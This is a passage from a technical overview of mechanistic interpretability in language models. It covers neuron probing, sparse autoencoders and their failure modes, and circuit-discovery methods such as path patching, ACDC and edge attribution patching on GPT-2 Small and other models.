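With k = 1, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that fire on French tokens and very little else. Other features take several neurons. In the early layers, some neurons seemed to detect a particular phrase, such as "social security", but on a wider range of text each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model rather than a toy one.

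### Why a good probe does not show use

A high F1 score shows that some neurons correlate with a label, but the procedure doesn't test whether later layers use those neurons.

A probe may also pick up a different property from the one the researchers had in mind. If they probe for politicians with a dataset of politicians' names and random tokens, the probe may pick up a feature for people. If the dataset contains only people's names, it may pick up a feature for political content in general. Gurnee and colleagues also describe a neuron that reached an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers. When they counted everything that made it fire, titles accounted for less than half. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they had barely affected the score.

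The result is similarly ambiguous when a probe needs several neurons. The property could be in superposition, or it could be a combination of simpler features that each have a neuron. For example, a model might recognise a living female footballer using one neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for football. A probe with k = 3 would do well in both cases.

To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to intervene. Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to zero and measured the change in loss (the error in predicting the next token). In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss rose by 8% on French passages and hardly changed on others, which is good evidence that the model uses the neuron. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. Larger models may spread the job over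 more neurons, or they may have other ways to tell that a text is French. In either case, we learn little about how much a large model depends on a neuron by finding that it detects French.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for open-ended studies has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's units are called latents, a neutral name, because a latent may not match a feature of the model.

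An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

f = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the original activation, f is a vector with one entry for each latent, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function g sets many of the entries to zero, and in the simplest version it is a ReLU. Each latent has one direction in the encoder, which determines when it switches on, and one in the decoder, which it adds to the reconstruction. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the second equation becomes

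ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Apart from the constant b_dec, this is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis. SAEs are therefore built on the assumption that features are directions, so researchers cannot use them to test whether that assumption is true.

The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Their dictionaries had 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension, and around 160 were active on a typical token in their main comparisons.

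Nobody tells the SAE what the latents should mean. Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active latents, weighted by the constant λ. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so without the penalty it could copy the activation through in an uninformative way. The penalty makes it use only a few latents at a time. Researchers hope that the loss is lowest when each latent has a direction that the model itself uses.

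The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is active, even when the matching latent has exactly the right direction. If a single such feature is active with strength x, training chooses the latent's strength z to minimise (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, z is 0 and the SAE misses the feature altogether.

Several later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

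### Labelling latents and testing the labels

After training, researchers have tens of thousands of latents identified only by number. To label one, they usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Interfaces for this work also show which output tokens the latent makes more likely and how often it fires. Because there are too many latents to label by hand, researchers often have a language model write the labels.

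A latent's label should be tested on new text. Korznikov and colleagues use a common procedure in which they give a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activate the latent and prompt it for a short description to use as the label. They then give a second copy of the model the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the latent, and have it classify each text as activating the latent or not. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct classifications, so random guessing would give 0.5.

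Labels based on the examples that activate a neuron or latent most strongly can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues studied one polysemantic neuron in the smallest Pythia model over 10 billion tokens. In 16 of its 20 strongest examples, it fired on the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have labelled it as a neuron for a fragment of German and missed the many other phrases that activate it. Latents should be less prone to this problem than neurons because SAEs are designed to separate such mixtures, but their labels can mislead in the same way.

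Steering tests how a latent affects the model's output. Researchers raise or lower the latent's value while the model runs, pass the changed reconstruction on to the later layers, and see how the predictions change. If the model starts to write French when they raise a latent labelled "French text", the label has some causal support. The test is limited because a large artificial change along a direction can alter the model's behaviour even if the model rarely uses that direction on its own. Removing the latent when it is already active on ordinary text comes closer to showing what the model depends on.

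*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a one-layer transformer. Human raters scored their confidence in each latent's interpretation from 0 to 3. In this and other early work on small models, researchers found latents for specific things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Rai and colleagues report that latents were easier to interpret than neurons in both human and automatic evaluations.

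In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. This answered the worry that SAEs would work only on toy models. But the researchers suspected that their SAEs had captured just a fraction of the model's features and had missed many rare or very specific concepts.

### Missing, split and absorbed features

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. The usual measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs reached about 0.85 on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The unexplained 15% of the variance might be noise, or it might contain features the model relies on.

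Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per activation, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest latent's direction was above 0.8.

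When all the artificial features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, which shows that the features were recoverable. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations. Still, the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the correct features.

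Braun and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions instead of reconstructing its activations, so that a feature counts for more if the model's output depends on it.

A second problem is *splitting*, where a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar process in neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts. None of these descriptions is wrong, but if the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, there is no obvious reason to treat any one list as the features the model itself uses.

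Leask and colleagues (2025) state this conclusion in their title, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. Even SAEs of the same size can find different features if they start from different random seeds. One can reasonably defend SAEs as tools for description by comparing them to maps of different scales, which show different things and are all useful. But accepting this defence means giving up the hope of a definitive list of features.

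*Absorption* is harder to defend, because it makes labels false. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and the word "snake" as directions a and b, which are at right angles and each have length 1. On the word "snake", the activation is a + b. A faithful SAE would represent this with two latents, each at strength 1, and incur a penalty of 2λ.

In another SAE, the "snake" latent might point along a + b, and the "begins with S" latent might stay off for this word. A single latent at strength √2, about 1.41, then reconstructs the activation exactly. The penalty is only 1.41λ, so training favors this solution. A researcher who looked at the "begins with S" latent would find that it fires on words that begin with S, with some unpredictable exceptions. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors merging the two features, because this frees one of its k places.

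Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied this failure, which they call feature absorption. Sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for meaning because an SAE can activate fewer latents by using one for properties that always occur together, even if the model treats them as two. One attempted repair, the Matryoshka SAE, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to keep general latents alongside specific ones. In the artificial test with common and rare features, it recovered slightly more of the moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent, and its total recovery stayed between 7% and 9%.

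### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how well an SAE would score if it had hardly learned anything. They trained SAEs in the normal way, but froze one part at random values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction are random, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random directions determine when each latent fires, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
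- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) does most of its learning while its decoder directions are still close to their initial values. After 5% of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

They compared the SAEs on standard tests. For probing, they picked the single latent that best matched a concept, such as a programming language, and measured how accurately it identified the concept, where chance is 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced the values of some latents with those from another text. A successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the city's language stays French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how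 often the other facts stay the same. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

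The word "match" overstates the result, because no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure, and different baselines do best on different measures. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. The causal editing score is the average of two parts, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would fail on the first and succeed on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit.

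The soft-frozen decoder does much better, but it is also much less random than it sounds. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to it. Each latent can therefore learn a good part of a feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 limit to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

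These results show that a high score on these tests means little unless one knows what a largely untrained SAE would score. The clearest example is the frozen encoder, whose latents fire according to random directions. About 30% of them still had interpretability scores above 0.7, because among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with a recognisable topic by chance. The results do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising the tests, not judging SAEs themselves.

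SAEs might learn features collectively, so that a group of latents captures a concept even if no single one does. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five latents at once and found that the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by a modest 3% to 8%. They also point out that relying on groups of latents would undermine the main uses of SAEs, since researchers label and steer latents one at a time.

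### Comparisons with simpler methods

Other researchers have tested SAEs on practical tasks. A team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes trained on SAE latents did worse than simple linear probes trained on the original activations. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. In the same year, Wu and colleagues used AxBench, a steering benchmark, and found that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did.

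These results are serious because they concern things SAEs were supposed to be good for. But they come from targeted tasks, where someone training a linear probe already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An SAE that discards some of the activation starts at a disadvantage on such tasks. The case for SAEs was always strongest where nobody knows what to look for. Linear probes can't be trained in that situation, but no simple score shows whether SAEs succeed in it.

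Another response is to blame the training task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that an SAE trained to reconstruct every token will use much of its capacity for spelling and formatting. A latent that seems to detect backtracking in a model's reasoning may just respond to the word "wait". It would then miss a change of plan expressed in other words, and fire on text about waiting for a bus.

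Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. One version reconstructs the average of its own chunk. Another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which may share the subject but not the wording. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, and gave every SAE 65,536 latents.

The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE to see how many represented more than a surface pattern. A latent passed if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation could explain. In the first version, 34.8% of latents passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. When the researchers removed the telltale words from examples of backtracking, the first version still detected 66% of the examples, while the SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%.

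This suggests that much of the problem comes from what researchers train SAEs to reconstruct. But two thirds of the latents still failed the test, and the gains are relative to other SAEs, so they do not overturn the results from DeepMind. Averaging also means that a latent can describe a passage of 500 tokens without showing which word carried the information.

### Does the model need the latent?

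None of these tests shows whether the model depends on an individual latent when processing ordinary text. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the simplest case they could find, latents that stand for one word and its variants. If the model depends on such a latent, removing it should make the model less likely to produce that word.

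The study used 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAE. For the causal test, it selected latents whose decoder direction was close to the model's vector for one particular token and much less close to the vectors for all others. The test set each latent to zero and measured the token's logit, which fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer.

The effect is real but often small. For latents that stand for numbers, the logit fell by 0.52 on average, and 58% of the latents changed it by more than 0.1. For those that stand for ordinary nouns, about half of the sample, the average fall was 0.06, and only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. Latents of this kind are also rare and may not be typical of the rest.

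More troublingly, the effect of removing a latent depended on the SAE family. On the same language model, removing a latent from one family could do lasting damage to the token's prediction. With another family, LlamaScope, other latents largely made up for the loss, and the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Changing only the activation function, the g in the encoder, did not explain the difference, and Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe. A finding that a model needs a certain feature may therefore depend partly on which SAE the researchers used.

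Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that labels based on activating texts describe when a latent fires but not what changes when it does. They instead infer the latent's role from the weights, without using any texts.

Researchers compare a latent's encoder direction with the model's input token vectors to see what tends to activate the latent. They then multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits to see which output tokens it promotes. A latent counts as *semantic* if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar representations in the model, and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. One such latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes words like "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

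By this standard, about 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of output tokens. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples, but the pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, hardly any latents in the early layers do this, but more than half do in the last layer. The early latents tend to recognise particular input tokens instead.

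Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation. They removed 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and compared the effect with that of removing non-semantic latents of similar size that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88–100% of pairs. The median change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. This was partly inevitable, because a latent that points towards a token's logit will raise it unless later layers interfere, but the test does confirm that later layers mostly leave the effect intact.

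Liu and Deng are aware that the weights explain only a minority of the Gemma latents. Most latents do not promote any recognisable group of words, even if a language model can write a plausible label for the texts on which they fire. Some may influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, an effect that would not appear in any list of promoted tokens. To find out what such latents do, researchers have to trace which later parts of the model use them.

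## Circuits made of attention heads and layers

Researchers traced connections between parts of language models before they had sparse autoencoders to look for features. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded that the circuits approach of the 2020 essay needed significant rethinking for language models. They had little success finding interpretable neurons in MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they worked mostly on small transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

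### Components as nodes

Attention heads are convenient units because they work in parallel, so researchers can study each one on its own. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can separate where a head attends from what it moves. If hᵢ now stands for the stream at position i of the text, the attention that a head pays from position i to position j depends on

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ

where the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If the head attends only to position j, it adds W_OV hⱼ to the stream at position i, where W_OV combines its value and output weights. Researchers can study the two matrices separately, and neither changes from one text to the next.

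In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues defined a circuit in a way that later studies adopted. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as attention heads or neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They noted that this definition is coarser than the 2020 one, whose nodes were features.

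The coarser definition let researchers study circuits without first solving the problem of features, because they can test whether a behaviour depends on a head without knowing everything the head represents. The graph is also small. GPT-2 Small has only 156 nodes when each attention head and each MLP layer counts as one.

A drawback of the new definition is that a node no longer has one meaning, because a head may do different jobs in different sentences. The definition also ties a circuit to a set of prompts. The account of curve detectors described what the weights do to any image, whereas a component that matters for one kind of sentence may be irrelevant to the rest of what the model does.

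### The induction circuit

The simplest well-understood example has two nodes. Given the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the spaces inside the name separate tokens, a model with this circuit predicts "urs". It works as follows:

1. At the position of "urs", a *previous-token head* attends one position back, to "D". It adds a vector to the stream at "urs" which records that the preceding token was "D".
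2. At the second "D", an *induction head* in a later layer forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from the streams at earlier positions, and the key at "urs" now contains the record of "D". The query matches this key, so the head attends to "urs".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "urs" into the stream at the second "D", which raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

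If x stands for the vector of a token and p for what the previous-token head wrote, the induction head's score for "urs" is

x_Dᵀ W_QK (x_urs + p_D) = x_Dᵀ W_QK x_urs + x_Dᵀ W_QK p_D

Because of the second term, the head attends to "urs", the token after the earlier "D", instead of to the "D" itself. The term is large at "urs" when the token before it is the same as the current token, whatever that token is. At the first "D", the recorded previous token is "Mr", so the term is small.

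The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head. A model with one layer of heads can only learn fixed associations, for instance that "C" often follows "B" when "A" occurred earlier in the text. An induction head can repeat a sequence that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

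Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would see it attend from "D" to "urs" and might guess its purpose, but couldn't tell that the head's keys depend on another head. Researchers have since looked for induction heads in many larger models.

### Choosing a behaviour and a graph

Rai and colleagues divide a circuit study into five steps: choose a behaviour and a dataset, define the graph, locate the important nodes and edges, interpret them, and evaluate the result. Their worked example is the study by Wang and colleagues, one of the first to apply all five steps to a natural behaviour of a trained language model. Wang and colleagues believed it was the largest such attempt at the time.

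The behaviour is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random single-token names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a component that promotes names in general.

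The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A circuit study needs a behaviour that the model performs reliably, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues used attention heads as the nodes of their graph and counted the same head at two token positions as two nodes. They left the MLP layers, token embeddings and layer normalisation out of the graph, but these parts still ran as usual in every experiment.

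### Path patching

The next step is to find out which heads matter. In ordinary activation patching, researchers replace a head's output with its output on a different sentence and see how the model's prediction changes. But the replacement also affects later heads, so the result mixes the head's direct effect with its indirect effects. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate one route through the model, from a sending head to a chosen receiver.

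For each sentence, they made a counterpart with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". It contains no repeated name and so has no single right answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store all activations.
2. Run it again on the original, with the sending head's output taken from the counterpart. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers recompute.
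3. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the route from sender to receiver was helping the model predict "Mary". A route counts as direct even if it passes through MLP layers, because the procedure blocks only routes through other heads.

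Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the final logits as the receiver, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose replacement lowered the logit difference sharply, and two in layers 10 and 11 whose replacement raised it. (They number layers and heads from zero.) Next, they took the queries of the three helpful heads as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. The values of those four led to earlier heads in turn. The result was 26 heads in seven classes:

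| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
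| Name mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the end, attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The circuit detects that "John" occurs twice, excludes it, and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, but that figure counts pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, so it is much less sparse when measured by heads.

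### What the heads do

Localisation shows that a head matters but not what it does. To interpret a head, researchers usually guess its function from its attention pattern and then test the guess with another method. The three name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to.

To test this, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's W_OV matrix, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. They then converted the result into logits. The head's *copy score* is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

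This is strong evidence because the copy score comes from the head's weights and does not depend on the attention pattern that suggested the guess. The negative name movers do the reverse, scoring 98% when the researchers flipped the sign of the matrix, compared with 12% for an average head. It is unclear why a model would learn heads that make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong.

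The S-inhibition heads needed a subtler experiment. They could be passing on the name "John", or they could be passing on the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position information but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Averaged over the dataset, the results fitted a simple sum:

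logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

The variable p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The variable t is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name, and −1 if it points to the other name. When only the position information is reversed, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model switched to preferring "John". When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position therefore matters more than the name, and the heads mainly pass along a pointer to a place in the text.

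This circuit also uses induction heads in a way the earlier account does not describe. On that account, an induction head at the second "John" should copy the token that followed the first one, "went". In this circuit, later heads use its output as a sign of where "John" first appeared, though Wang and colleagues did not establish how that works. The same component evidently serves more than one purpose, so a label based on its role in one circuit may not describe its role in another.

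### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating a circuit, all of which involve knocking out heads. They did this by *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that there is a name at this position. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, since later parts of the model may rely on its average value.

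F(C) is the average logit difference when the model runs with only the circuit C intact, and F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model M.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. However, all the MLP layers were still running. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit's faithfulness therefore depends on the MLP layers, whose contribution it does not explain.

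**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything that the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which is sufficient. A circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful, yet it would miss half the explanation. So the circuit and the model should also behave alike when one damages both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

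should be small.

The backup name movers show that this worry is realistic. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that the model was robust to such losses because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which built K one node at a time to maximize the gap, found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the most demanding version of the test. Most of the subsets the search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

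**Minimality** requires every node to be needed. For each node v, there should be some subset K such that removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, particularly since the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to evaluate a circuit, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut members of two other classes. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so this measure would favor the simpler circuit even though it omits half the heads. The simpler circuit did clearly worse when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, although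 the greedy search found equally large failures in both circuits.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place lowered it to 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

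### Pruning edges automatically

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this search, but people still had to choose the behaviour and interpret the result. Its graph of GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, mainly because every earlier component can feed separately into a head's queries, keys and values.

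Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the whole graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time. To test an edge, it replaces the activation that the edge carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour. It then compares the resulting predictions with those of the full model G, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If H is the graph so far and H′ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

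KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

The threshold τ is the researcher's choice, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed by hand: GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier researchers had also found, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

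On other tasks the results were less consistent, and Conmy and colleagues called the algorithm "not robust". They scored ACDC and two competing methods by how well each separated the edges of published circuits from all other edges. ACDC did best on three of the five tasks, including indirect object identification, but the scores depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the metric. Two of the test models were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so their correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used corrupted prompts.

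For the other three tasks, the reference circuits were ones that people had found, largely with the same kind of patching. A high score there shows that the algorithm reproduces the manual method, including any mistakes. ACDC also has trouble with redundancy. If two edges do the same job, it can delete the first one it tests, because the second compensates, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which edge remains depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected the results.

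### Estimating all effects at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is too slow for large models. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the effects instead of measuring them. It needs the gradient, a number for each activation that gives the rate at which the metric changes as that activation changes. A single backward pass through the model yields the gradients for every activation. The estimated effect of patching is then the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient:

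effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · g

Rai and colleagues report that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, instead of tens of thousands of separate runs.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, so it can be badly wrong when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP wrongly estimates that patching has no effect.

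EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by averaging. It computes the gradient at m points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input:

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

In the example, three points with activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have gradients of 1, 0 and 0, which average one third. Multiplying this average by the difference of −3 gives −1, the true effect. The amount of computation grows with m but not with the number of edges, so the method remains practical for larger models. It is still an approximation, and researchers have to patch the selected edges to confirm that they matter.

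### The circuits since then

The induction and indirect-object circuits are early examples of circuit research on language models, and Barez and colleagues list both in their account of how this research spread from vision models. Researchers have since studied larger models. Rai and colleagues cite a 2023 study of multiple-choice question answering in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and a 2024 study of arithmetic in Llama3-8B. The arithmetic study narrowed the attention heads to 6 for addition and 20 for multiplication, but each circuit still includes every MLP layer in the model.

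Researchers still use the indirect-object task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit. It reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small, well below the 99.3% in the original study. The two figures probably measure different things, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still predict a third word.

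Because the circuit is well known, an automated researcher tested on it could give a mostly correct description by recalling the literature, without examining the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, names the main classes of heads. The answer is mostly correct, but it credits the work to Anthropic, although the team was at Redwood Research. It also says that the S-inhibition heads lower the logit of "John", when they act on the name movers' attention.

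In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two automated methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, to see whether they agree. Relevance patching is newer and replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. The comparison covered six tasks in five models with between 234 and 1,188 components, and was part of a larger study of whether circuits are stable across inputs and specific to their tasks. For each input they kept the top 10% of components, and they defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the inputs.

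The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, so on average 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share a little over a third of their components. Li and Subramani also found only a weak correlation, 0.36, between the scores that the methods gave to components on the same input. Some of the disagreement could come from redundancy, if several components do the same work and each method picks out a different one. But a researcher who has run only one method cannot tell which of its components the other would also have found.

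The methods also tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components that EAP-IG selected. Each model has 234 components, 26 of them MLP layers, so the top 10% (23 components) is close to a list of all the MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and a circuit at this level does not show what individual neurons compute.

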